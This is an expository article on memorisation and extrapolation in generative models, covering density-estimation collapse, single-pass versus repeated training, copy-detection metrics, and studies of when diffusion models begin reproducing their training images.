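# Memorisation and extrapolation in generative models trained on repeated or single-pass data

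## What a generative model can learn from a finite sample

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or passages of text, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Statistical theory treats the collection as a finite sample from a probability distribution, called the underlying density or population distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible photograph or passage. The goal of training is to make the model's own distribution match the underlying density. But training uses only the sample, and a model can do well on the sample either by storing its examples or by learning regularities that they share with examples outside it. How much a model does of each depends heavily on whether training uses the same examples many times or uses each one once.

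Most of the evidence comes from language models and diffusion models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, and the probability it gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. A diffusion model, the kind usually used for images, learns to remove noise from examples, and it generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Learning to remove noise amounts to learning the score, the gradient of the log density of noised data, which points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable.

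Likelihood is the probability, or for continuous data the probability density, that a model assigns to a set of examples. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the likelihood, averaged over the examples. (Diffusion models use a denoising error instead, but the problem described below affects them too.) Each training step computes the loss and its gradient on a small batch of examples, then moves the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A pass, or epoch, is one run through the whole training set, and single-pass training uses each example only once. An exposure is one use of an example, or an exact copy of it, in a training step, so ten passes over a thousand distinct images make ten thousand exposures but only a thousand unique images.

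### The best fit to a fixed set

When a generative model is trained repeatedly on the same *n* distinct examples, its target is the empirical distribution, which gives each example probability 1/*n* and everything else probability zero. The best possible fit is a model that matches this distribution exactly and therefore generates only training examples. For discrete data such as text, this follows because the average loss equals the entropy of the empirical distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the model. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

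With continuous data the pull is stronger still, because a density has no ceiling. A simple way to turn a sample into a density, set out in the University of Helsinki's *Density estimation and cross validation*, is to place a small bump on every observation and average the bumps. Take training points 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and put on each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) bump of width *h*, meaning a standard deviation of *h*:

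f(x) = ⅓ [ N(x; 0, h²) + N(x; 1, h²) + N(x; 3, h²) ]

Training can adjust only the width. The table compares two settings, with the point 2 representing a fresh example.

| | Width 0.1 | Width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Density at training point 0 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| Density at training point 1 | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| Density at training point 3 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| Density at new point 2 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.07 |
| Mean log density, training points | 0.29 | −1.24 |
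| Log density, new point | −49.0 | −2.6 |

The narrow fit gives each old point a log density about 1.5 units higher than the wide fit does, but it gives the new point one more than 46 units lower. Narrowing the bumps further, to 0.01, raises the density at every training point to about 13. (A density may exceed 1, as long as the area under the curve is 1.) Narrowing them again would raise it further, so no width above zero is best for the training points. The slopes show how a single training step would change the width. At width 0.5, the log density at point 0 changes at a rate of about −1 per unit of added width, so another step on that point would narrow the bumps. At point 2, which is new, the rate is about +6, so a step on it would widen them.

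Bölat, Tindemans and Palensky (2023), in *Stable Training of Probabilistic Models Using the Leave-One-Out Maximum Log-Likelihood Objective*, proved a general version for bumps with separate widths. The total log-likelihood goes to infinity if and only if at least one width goes to zero, whatever the shape of the rest of the density.

Statisticians knew of this problem long before large neural networks. Their standard remedy is to score each point with a density built only from the other points, which stops points from "explaining themselves", as *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* (2018) puts it. On the three points above, the mean log density under this rule is about −99 at width 0.1 and −4.9 at width 0.5, and the best width is about 1.9. Bölat and colleagues showed that the rule prevents collapse altogether, provided that no data point repeats. If one does,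 the bump around its copy is centred exactly on the point left out, so a spike there raises the score again.

Three observations are not enough to determine whether the underlying density gives much weight to 2. If the data could only take the values 0, 1 and 3, the narrow fit would be better. Only further draws from the same source can distinguish the two cases.

### Why a single pass is different

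A further draw from the same source is exactly what single-pass training supplies at every step. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, turned this into an argument about what such training optimises. Let *w* be the weights just before some step and *x* the example that the step will use. The weights depend on their starting values and on the examples of earlier steps. In a single pass, *x* is not among those. If the examples are independent draws from the underlying density, it follows that *x* is independent of *w*: someone who knew the weights would have no clue from them about which example comes next. Hold the weights at *w*, then, and the expected loss on *x* is the average loss over the whole underlying density, which is the expected test loss:

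E[ −log q_w(x) | w ] = test loss at w

where q_w is the model's density with weights *w*. The gradient of an average is, under mild conditions, the average of the gradients, so the equality carries over. Each step is noisy, but its expected direction is downhill on the test loss. In statistical terms, the gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss.

On a second pass, *x* is no longer independent of the weights, because they have already moved in response to it. The loss on *x* will therefore tend to understate the loss on unseen data. Aitchison also explains that with several passes, the examples come from the empirical distribution, where repeats are common, rather than from the underlying density, where they are usually rare. The training steps then follow the gradient of the loss that is minimised by the set of spikes at the training examples.

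Bottou and Le Cun (2003), in *Large Scale Online Learning*, noted that an algorithm minimises the empirical error when it draws from a fixed set of examples, and the expected error when it receives fresh ones. In their simulation, one pass through the data gave virtually the same test error as a method that made repeated passes over the same number of examples, and it took less computing time. Their model was a single unit with twenty inputs, so this is weak evidence about how efficiently a large network uses one pass.

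The argument also requires that the order of the examples not depend on what they contain. *Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) states that one pass is equivalent to fresh sampling under this condition. Ordinary shuffling meets it, but sorting the data from easy to hard does not.

Aitchison's result concerns average loss over the underlying density, and a model can do very well on an average over trillions of tokens while having memorised a few passages nearly word for word. A step whose expected direction is right for the whole density still moves the weights towards fitting the one example it uses, and experiments have found traces of single exposures. Unbiased steps also do not guarantee that the loss reaches its minimum, since the data may run out long before then. Aitchison grants that a model which starts out overfitted may still be overfitted after a little single-pass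 training.

If a licence notice appears fifty times in a corpus, a single pass trains the model on it fifty times. Whether the copies count as independent draws depends on where they came from. If fifty independent web pages carry the notice, each copy is a legitimate draw, and a test set from the same source would contain the notice too. If a faulty download script produced the copies, they are not independent, and the model is in effect trained on that text for fifty passes.

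Reusing training data breaks independence but need not do harm at once. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared repeated and single-pass training in image classifiers, which label images rather than generate them. To get enough data, they used a diffusion model to make six million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They trained one copy of each network on 50,000 of these for 100 passes and another on five million for one pass, with the same number of steps. The two copies had similar test error until the one trained on repeated data had nearly fitted its training set, which they defined as 1% training error. Across 500 randomly chosen architectures, the final test errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. Training on repeated data can therefore look much like training on fresh data for a long time,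 at least when measured by a classifier's error on new images, which does not capture the risk of a generative model copying its training data.

### Memorisation and how to detect it

Memorisation is the storage of information about particular training examples beyond what the underlying density implies. A language model can learn to continue "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" without any particular document, but it can't complete a stranger's phone number printed on one web page without having trained on that page. For language models, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) defines memorisation more loosely, as occurring when training has led the model to place unusually high probability on specific sequences from its training data.

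Extrapolation, by contrast, is the ability to generate examples that are absent from the training set but belong to the underlying density, and to give them suitable probability. In the three-point example, if the data source produces values near 2, only the wide fit extrapolates to them.

Researchers have neither a unified definition of memorisation nor a standard way to evaluate it, according to *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026). The most common test compares a generated sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest training examples, and counts the sample as a copy if the nearest is much closer. The share of samples counted as copies is called the memorisation ratio. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) applies this test to models trained on 4,096 photographs of faces, and counts a sample as memorised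 if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses squared distances, for which the same threshold would be one ninth.

The three points show why such a ratio needs a baseline. The one-third rule correctly counts more than 99% of samples from the narrow fit as copies, but it also flags about two-thirds of samples from the wide fit, because a random sample on a short line with three points often lands near one of them. This is less of a problem for high-dimensional images, which leave far more empty space, but shifting a picture by a few pixels can greatly increase its measured distance from the original. Many researchers therefore measure similarity between features that a separate neural network extracts.

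Held-out examples, which are real examples from the same source that were not used in training, provide a baseline for judging whether a model copies its training data. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports that its generated images had an average similarity of 0.850 to their nearest neighbours among 1.28 million training images, compared with 0.890 for held-out photographs. On average, then, the generated images were no closer to the training set than new photographs are. This rules out wholesale copying but not a handful of copies, which an average would hide. A low similarity can also mean that the generated images don't closely resemble any real photographs.

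*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) compares ranks of distances, which leads to a subtler error. The test counts it as evidence of memorisation if generated samples lie systematically nearer the training set than held-out samples do. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) built a counterexample using data from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and a "model" that samples from a somewhat narrower Gaussian without ever seeing the training set. Its samples cluster where data are dense, so they lie close to every real point, whether used in training or not, and the test wrongly indicates strong copying. In its usual form, the test raised 10 false alarms on 24 trained generators that reproduced essentially none of their training data. Their alternative reshuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real images and checks whether the model's samples resemble the true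 training images more than chance would allow. When they also counted only near-duplicates, the false alarms fell to zero.

With near-duplicates as the criterion, the effect of sample size is stark. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps each and drew 500 samples from every model:

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
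| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

For the two largest sets, the check for copies covered only 2,000 of the training images, so it could have missed a few. With the number of training steps fixed, the model also sees each image more often when the set is smaller, so the table alone is not enough to separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of repeating them.

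### Leaving one example out

A model can depend on an example without ever emitting it in a few hundred samples. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, proposed a measure that does not rely on sampling. Train the model with example *i* in the training set and again without it, and compare the log probability that it gives to the example:

M(i) = log P(xᵢ | all data) − log P(xᵢ | all data except xᵢ)

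Here P averages over the random elements of training, such as the starting weights. A score of zero means that including the example in the training data did not change its probability.

The arithmetic is easy in the three-point example because "training" only consists of placing bumps. At width 0.5, the density at point 0 is 0.30 with its own bump and 0.054 without it, a ratio of about 6 and a score of 1.7. At point 3, which has no close neighbour, the density falls from 0.27 to 0.00013, a ratio of about 2,000 and a score of 7.6. So even in the wide fit, which handles the new point tolerably, nearly all the density around 3 comes from one observation, a local dependence that the loss does not measure.

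Retraining a model once per example is infeasible for a real dataset, so van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten parts, trained with each part left out in turn, and repeated this with ten random splits. Each example was therefore missing from the training data of ten of the hundred models. Their models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and learn to reconstruct it. Many of the most memorised images were unremarkable. In a large set of celebrity photographs, more than half of the top 5% by memorisation score had quite ordinary probabilities once they were in the training set.

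They also found memorisation without overfitting. Overfitting is the stage at which training loss keeps falling while loss on held-out data rises. In a run on handwritten digits with a low learning rate, no gap opened between training and held-out loss, but one image's log probability was about −178 when the model was trained without it and −97, about average for its digit, when the model was trained with it. With a higher learning rate, large memorisation scores appeared before the gap did. A criterion based on loss curves can therefore give a later date for memorisation onset, the training step at which a study first detects overfitting or copying, than one based on single examples.

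The measure only works for models whose probabilities can be computed, its values are not comparable between datasets, and it misses duplicates, because removing one copy leaves the other in place. It also did not correlate strongly with a nearest-neighbour ratio in van den Burg and Williams's experiments, so finding no sign of memorisation with one of these measures is poor evidence about the other. Other researchers measure memorisation in bits and compare it with a model's capacity, the most information about its training data that it can store.

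### Novelty and fidelity

A model can avoid copying its training data and still match the underlying density poorly. If the bumps in the three-point example are widened to 100, the model copies almost nothing, but only about one sample in eighty falls between 0 and 3. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) distinguish novelty, which is not copying the training set, from fidelity, which is matching the underlying density. They say a model generalises only if it has both. Pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity, and a model that replays its training set has no novelty, even though its fidelity is high by most measures.

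A classifier can fit every label in its training set and still label new images correctly. But Marion and Wu point out that a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly has learned the empirical score, the score computed from the training examples alone, and following that score reproduces the examples. A generator therefore has to stop short of the best fit to its training data, and the loss on that data doesn't show where to stop.

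The usual quality measure for images does not detect copying either. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares summary statistics of features between a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones, and copying the real batch can improve it. Using held-out images for the comparison does not solve the problem. Marion and Wu tracked FID against both training and test images while their models went from producing new pictures to producing copies, and the two values stayed almost equal throughout. Both sets are samples from the same distribution, so a batch of images that is close to one is close to the other. Test loss does reflect the change, but it correlates poorly with how good the pictures look, so Marion and Wu recorded a copying score alongside FID and test loss.

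## Image models trained for longer and longer on a fixed set of pictures

Majhi and Bagchi trained all their small models for the same number of steps and counted the copies once, at the end. Researchers have to keep training on a fixed set and test for copies along the way to learn when copying begins, and whether it depends on the number of pictures or on how often the model processes each one. Several groups have done this with diffusion models, some for millions of steps. They agree that a model produces new images for a long time before it produces copies, and that this period grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. They disagree about whether repetition causes the copying.

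### When copying begins

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) shrank celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection to 32 by 32 pixels and converted them to greyscale. They trained a U-Net, the usual type of network for removing noise from images, on sets of between 128 and 32,768 faces. Their main network had four million weights. Training runs lasted between two million and 11 million steps. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces and counted the copies with the one-third rule for nearest-neighbour distances.

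They tracked picture quality with the FID. Its formula uses the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features of the generated pictures (g) and the real ones (r):

FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr[ Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½ ]

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and zero means that the two batches have the same mean and covariance. The value also depends on the choice of reference pictures and the number of samples, so FIDs from differently designed studies are not comparable.

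In the runs on faces, the FID fell quickly and levelled off near step 100,000 whatever the size *n* of the training set, but copying began later for larger *n*. When Bonnaire and colleagues divided the number of steps by *n*, the copying curves lined up and began to rise at around 300, so copying began near step 300*n*. That is about step 307,000 for 1,024 faces and nearly step ten million for 32,768. One model trained on 1,024 faces had an FID of 35.1 at step 190,000, and none of its 10,000 samples was a copy. By step 1.62 million, 47.2% of its samples were copies.

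The two times are equal at about 333 faces, where 300*n* equals 100,000. With fewer faces, the model starts to copy before its pictures reach their best quality. With more, there is a period of training when the pictures are already good but are not yet copies, and each additional face lengthens this period by about 300 steps.

Overfitting appears in the loss before it does in the samples. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the loss at one low noise level on the training faces and on 2,048 held-out faces. The two losses were almost identical at first, then diverged at a step that was again proportional to *n* but consistently came before the first copies appeared.

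Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, independently checked this with the same kind of small grey faces. With 1,024 faces, the held-out loss reached its minimum at step 45,000, the first copies appeared at step 90,000, and the share of copies passed 1% only at step 155,000. The onsets for sets of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 faces again lined up when they divided the steps by *n*. But the first copies appeared at only about 88 steps per face, and the share passed 1% at about 151, well short of 300. Onset was therefore proportional to *n* in both laboratories but with a different constant, so 300 is best read as specific to one training recipe.

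### Larger networks and text

A network with four million parameters is small by current standards. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained one with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 colour images from CIFAR-10. The largest set contains about 50 million pixel values, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters, so any delay in copying the images is unlikely to be due to a lack of capacity. Each run lasted 262,144 steps with batches of 128, or 2,048 passes over the largest set and 16,384 over the smallest.

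At first the training loss and the held-out loss fell together. After they separated, the share of copies climbed steadily. By the end of training it ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. Favero and colleagues defined the onset as the step at which the gap between the two losses exceeds a fixed threshold, and they fitted a power law to it:

onset step ∝ n^β

The exponent β was close to 1 for several choices of threshold. When fitted to sets of at most 2,048 images, the law predicted the onset for 16,384 images with an error of about 12%.

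They found the same pattern in text, using a masked diffusion model, in which the "noise" is hidden characters that the network learns to fill in. The model had about 165 million parameters, and its training sets were 64 to 1,024 passages of 256 characters each from text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia. The model first improved on held-out text. Then its held-out loss rose sharply and it began to reproduce training passages with a few wrong letters. The training time before this began was again proportional to the number of passages. The result extends the law to a second kind of data, but the largest training set was only about as long as a short novel, so it is only weak evidence about text models of ordinary size.

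A model with extensive earlier training behaved similarly. Favero and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used text-to-image model, on up to 8,192 captioned pictures. The training and held-out losses again began to separate after a number of steps proportional to the size of the set. After 8,192 steps, which is 16 passes at their batch size of 16, the generated pictures were about as different from the training pictures as those pictures were from one another. After 512 passes, the generated pictures' average similarity to the nearest training picture had doubled. Both this group and Bonnaire and colleagues derive this linear relationship mathematically for simplified models.

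### Stopping in time

If copying starts at a predictable step, training can be stopped before it. Favero and colleagues did this with the model trained on 16,384 images. At the onset step, its FID was 5.4, measured against all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. They generated 32,768 images at each checkpoint and found no copies at the onset step, which suggests a true rate below about one in ten thousand. Both measures worsened with further training, as the FID rose again and copies accumulated.

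Early stopping does not make up for a lack of data. When the training set is too small, the model can start memorising before it has learned the deeper structure of the data, as happened in Favero and colleagues' experiments with an artificial grammar.

Marion and Wu argue that commercial image models seldom copy largely because of the linear law and because training always stops at some point. At 300 steps per image, a model trained on a billion pictures would take 300 billion steps to reach the onset. Even ten steps per image would require far more steps than is practical. A billion pictures is tens of thousands of times more than the largest set in these experiments, but the margin is so wide that the exact number of steps per image hardly matters. The argument applies to distinct pictures. Stable Diffusion does reproduce some of its training images, and earlier researchers attributed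 such cases largely to duplicates in the training data, which can bring the onset forward for the duplicated pictures without changing it for the rest.

Choosing when to stop training is harder in practice than the smooth curves suggest. Held-out loss gave an early warning in the experiments on CelebA and CIFAR-10, but not in those of Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They trained on small sets from ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs of objects and animals, and held-out loss kept falling for every size of set even as the share of copies rose. One likely reason is that they averaged the error over all noise levels, whereas Bonnaire and colleagues and Verma and colleagues looked at a single low level. A model that is learning individual pictures departs most from the underlying density when there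 is little noise, and averaging over all levels can hide this departure.

Sule and colleagues propose watching the curvature of the loss instead, which is how sharply the loss bends when the picture itself changes slightly. This avoids having to generate thousands of samples. On the face data, the average curvature at held-out pictures separated from the curvature at training pictures just as copying accelerated. On ImageNet, however, the relative gap peaked only when most of the models were already copying, which Sule and colleagues acknowledge is too late to mark when copying begins.

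Counting copies can also miss memorisation. Verma and colleagues found that the learned score begins to point inwards around individual training images before any copies appear in ordinary samples. By repeatedly adding a little noise to an image and removing it again, they recovered training pictures from checkpoints where the usual test had found no copies. Stopping training before the first copy appears therefore makes users less likely to come across one, but it offers less protection against someone who has the model and is trying to extract its training data.

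### Larger models copy sooner and draw better

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets of 3 million to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10. The larger networks started to copy sooner, but when each network was stopped before it began copying, the larger ones had better fidelity. The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that using a smaller network is the safest way to avoid copying. Marion and Wu measured fidelity with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features of two batches of pictures onto many lines and compares how the points are spread along each line.

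Bonnaire and colleagues' tests of different network widths on face images suggest why the two effects go together. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, halved both the time it took for quality to level off and the time to the first copies. A larger network went through the same stages faster, and the training set size at which the two times cross stayed about the same. Their networks had between 1 million and 16 million parameters, too narrow a range to establish a general rule.

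In Marion and Wu's runs, larger training sets gave better fidelity and slowed the growth in copies once copying had begun. Smaller batches and higher learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights) also improved the best fidelity reached before copying began. Raising the learning rate did not bring copying forward in proportion. When they rescaled the step count by the learning rate, the curves did not line up, and copying started at a later rescaled step count at high rates. The highest rate they tested was close to the point at which training breaks down, where larger steps stop producing proportionally faster learning.

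In Marion and Wu's runs, the FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance were each nearly the same for training and test images, so comparing the two sets with either metric does not reveal the onset. The FID also changed differently during training from one experiment to another. In the half-billion-parameter model, it was lowest at the onset and then rose. On the faces, it levelled off and stayed roughly flat until copying began. In Marion and Wu's representative run, on 2,048 images, it fell, rose for a while and then fell again, whether measured against training or test images.

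Marion and Wu had expected a single fall followed by a rise. They suspected that the model might be learning coarse structure and fine detail at different times, but they found no pattern when they separated the loss by noise level. They note a similar bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' curve for 1,024 faces, but saw none in their own experiments on ImageNet. The cause is unknown. Someone who stopped training when FID first worsened could be reacting to this bump rather than to memorisation.

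### Is repetition the cause?

The linear law may arise because a model needs a certain number of exposures to a picture before it can copy it. A larger set takes longer to get through, so the onset would come later in proportion to *n*. The numbers for the faces fit this explanation well. For sets of 512 or more, Bonnaire and colleagues used batches of 512 images. By step 300*n* the model has processed 512 × 300*n* images, which is 153,600 exposures per picture regardless of *n*. As long as the batch size is fixed, "300 steps per training image" and "about 154,000 exposures per image" describe the same moment, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish them.

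Full-batch training can test whether copying starts after a fixed number of exposures. Every step uses the whole set, so each picture has one exposure per step, and a fixed threshold would put the onset of copying at the same step for every size of set. Bonnaire and colleagues trained this way on sets of 128 to 512 faces, and the onset still grew in proportion to *n*. The table shows the number of exposures that the 300*n* rule implies.

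| Faces in the set | Batch size | Step of onset at 300*n* | Exposures per face at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 38,400 | 38,400 |
| 256 | 256 | 76,800 | 76,800 |
| 512 | 512 | 153,600 | 153,600 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 307,200 | 153,600 |
| 32,768 | 512 | 9,830,400 | 153,600 |

They repeated the test over a wider range of set sizes with artificial data, drawing between 256 and 4,096 points from two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions and training a small network on the whole set at every step. Memorisation again began after a number of steps proportional to *n*, so a set sixteen times larger needed about sixteen times as many exposures per point. They conclude that repetition is not the cause of memorisation, and that a larger set changes the loss itself so that overfitting takes more steps.

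Favero and colleagues reached the same conclusion by keeping the training set fixed and changing the batch size. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 128 Gaussian points in 64 dimensions, with batch sizes from 8 to the full 128. Memorisation began at essentially the same step for all batch sizes, even though the largest batch gives each point sixteen times as many exposures per step as the smallest.

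Marion and Wu's results on CIFAR-10 contradict this. They varied the batch size from 16 to 128 and found that the step at which the test loss diverged from the training loss was roughly inversely proportional to batch size. Their curves for different dataset and batch sizes lined up when they rescaled the steps by both, which amounts to measuring training in passes through the dataset. This is what one would expect if copying began after a fixed number of exposures.

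| Data | Size of set | Batch size | Optimiser | Step of onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 128 to 512 | whole set | SGD | proportional to set size |
| Two Gaussian clusters | 256 to 4,096 | whole set | SGD or Adam | proportional to set size |
| One Gaussian cluster | 128 | 8 to 128 | SGD | the same for every batch size |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 16 to 128 | Adam | inversely proportional to batch size |

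The conflict may be partly due to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient, often averaged over recent steps. Adam also divides each update by the typical recent size of the gradient. In small batches much of the gradient can be random noise, which shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so under Adam a larger batch may let more of each update go towards reducing the loss. But a batch eight times larger would then speed up training only about 2.8 times, not eight. Bonnaire and colleagues' full-batch runs on the two clusters also gave an onset proportional to *n* under both Adam and SGD, so on this evidence Adam can't explain the whole conflict.

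Batch size may also explain the difference in results, because the ranges tested hardly overlap. Marion and Wu's batches made up between 0.8% and 6% of a set of 2,048 images, while Favero and colleagues' batches ranged from 6% of the set to all of it. The onset may depend on the number of passes when batches are a tiny part of the set, and on the number of steps when they are a large part. The networks and data also differ, and a shallow network trained on Gaussian points only loosely resembles a U-Net trained on photographs.

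None of these papers reconciles the findings. Marion and Wu cite both earlier groups for the linear law and say that the role of batch size appears to be undocumented, but they do not discuss the full-batch result. Testing both optimisers on one set of photographs, with batch sizes ranging from small to the whole set, would do much to resolve the disagreement.

The dispute is partly about what counts as repetition. The loss is averaged over the batch, so one exposure in a batch of 512 supplies 1/512 of that step's gradient. Over many steps, each of the *n* images supplies on average 1/*n* of the total, whatever the batch size. By step 300*n*, each image has therefore supplied the equivalent of 300 steps. The full-batch experiments rule out a fixed number of exposures as the trigger for memorisation. They are consistent with a fixed total contribution from each image, which also builds up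 through repetition. Marion and Wu's runs do not fit that explanation either, because the total contribution at the onset was smaller for larger batches.

Differences between studies also make it implausible that copying always begins after the same number of exposures. Sule and colleagues trained on similar grey faces with Adam and batches of 128. Copying rose sharply near step 1,000 for 128 faces and near step 100,000 for 10,240, or after roughly 1,000 and 1,250 exposures per face. Bonnaire and colleagues' figure for SGD was over a hundred times higher. Within Sule and colleagues' setup, the count is nearly constant, as expected under either account when the batch size is fixed.

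Every model in these experiments that reproduced its training set had gone through it many times, so the full-batch result does not show that diffusion models copy without repetition. It is still unclear whether steps or passes better predict when copying begins, which matters to anyone who plans to stop training early. A stopping point worked out on small sets should carry over to a larger one if the batch size stays the same, as Favero and colleagues' forecast did. If the batch size also changes, steps and passes predict different stopping points, and the earlier one is the more cautious choice.

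### Faces and ImageNet

Copying depends on more than the number of training pictures. In October 2026, Sule and colleagues reported results for models trained on 10,240 pictures from CelebA, a set of faces, and models trained on 10,240 from ImageNet. They trained models with noise prediction, where the network estimates the noise in a picture, and with flow matching, where it estimates the direction of a straight path from noise to picture. By the end of training with noise prediction, about 23% of samples from the CelebA model were copies, compared with about 0% for ImageNet. With flow matching, the shares were about 40% for CelebA and about 0.1% for ImageNet.

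The difference may be due to variety, since faces resemble one another more than ImageNet pictures do, but the two collections also differed in format. The faces were greyscale and 32 pixels square, or 1,024 numbers per picture, while the ImageNet pictures were in colour and 64 pixels square, or 12,288 numbers per picture. A set of 10,240 faces therefore holds about as many numbers as 850 ImageNet pictures.

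Sule and colleagues' runs on smaller ImageNet sets, which all used noise prediction and batches of 128, help show how much this matters. The table gives the step at which copies first appeared and persisted among 10,000 samples, except in the last row, where three copies appeared at a single checkpoint.

| ImageNet pictures | First copies (step) | Steps per picture | Share of copies later in training |
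|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,000 | 23 | 99.8% |
| 256 | 5,000 | 20 | 95.5% |
| 512 | 7,000 | 14 | 85.0% |
| 1,024 | 20,000 | 20 | 19.9% |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 49 | 0.57% |
| 4,096 | 500,000 | 122 | 0.03% |

With noise prediction, the peak share of copies was 19.9% on 1,024 ImageNet pictures, close to the 23% on ten times as many faces, so the amount of pixel data could explain most of the gap by itself. Flow matching fits this explanation less well, because it gave 96.2% copies on 1,024 ImageNet pictures, far more than the 40% on 10,240 faces. The ImageNet results also show that the choice of objective can turn a model that copies occasionally into one that almost always copies.

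The table also shows a limit to the linear law. Up to 1,024 pictures, the number of steps per picture before the first copies appear stays within a factor of two, but with 2,048 pictures the first copies take five times as many steps as with 1,024. The exact steps are uncertain because some are based on only two or three copies and the checkpoints are far apart. Even so, a straight line fitted to the smaller sets predicts the first copies for 2,048 pictures near step 40,000, and there were still none at step 70,000. The network may have been running out of capacity. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that, above a certain set size, a given network can no longer represent the empirical score and will not memorise however long it trains. Testing whether ImageNet's variety gives any protection against memorisation beyond this effect would require training on both collections at the same resolution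 and in the same colours.

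## Why copying comes late in diffusion training

The U-Nets that ended up copying faces and CIFAR-10 pictures first generated new ones for many thousands of steps, even though a model that only copies would have the lowest training loss. For diffusion models, the function that minimises this loss has an exact formula, and most explanations of the delay start from it. At low noise, this function changes very steeply between training examples. In simplified networks, fitting these steep changes takes a training time proportional to the number of examples, *n*.

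### The function that minimises the loss

Each training step takes an example xᵢ and adds Gaussian noise of width σ to it, which gives a noisy point y = xᵢ + σξ, where ξ is standard Gaussian noise. (Many models also shrink the example as they add noise, but this changes little in what follows.) The network s has to output the direction back. At one noise level, its average loss over the training set is

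L(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ‖ s(xᵢ + σξ) + ξ/σ ‖²

The target, −ξ/σ, equals (xᵢ − y)/σ². This is the vector from the noisy point y to the training example xᵢ that it was made from, divided by the variance of the noise.

The network receives only y, and the same y could have come from any of the examples with a different draw of noise. A squared error is smallest when the prediction is the mean of the possible targets. The best output at y is therefore an average of the arrows to all the examples, each weighted by the probability that y came from that example:

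s_emp(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) (xᵢ − y)/σ²

wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

This is the empirical score, the gradient of the log of a density with a Gaussian bump of width σ on every training example, as in the three-point example.

Two training examples on a line, at −1 and 1, show why following this function reproduces the training set. The weight on the example at 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2y/σ²)), and the weighted average of the two examples is tanh(y/σ²). Suppose a simple sampler has reached y = 0.2 at noise width σ = 1 and then lowers the noise in four steps. At each step, it computes the weighted average and moves the point towards it, reducing the distance between them in the same proportion as the noise.

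| Noise width σ | Position y | Weight on the example at 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | | |

At width 1 the two examples have almost equal weights and the point hardly moves. By width 0.2 the weight on the example at −1 is less than one in ten billion, and the point moves straight to 1. A start at −0.2 would end at −1, and only a start at exactly 0 would end at neither example. The weights become all-or-nothing because the noise variance divides the squared distances in the exponent, so noise ten times narrower makes the exponents a hundred times larger.

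Flow matching has an equivalent formula. The velocity it gives grows without limit near the end of generation unless the sample is already at a training example (Bertrand and Massias's 2026 tutorial, *Diffusion and Flow Matching*).

With images, a single training example dominates at much higher noise, because the squared distances add up over thousands of pixel values. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* using CIFAR-10, where each image consists of 3,072 numbers. One training image had nearly all the weight before generation was a fifth of the way from noise to image. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, this happened much later.

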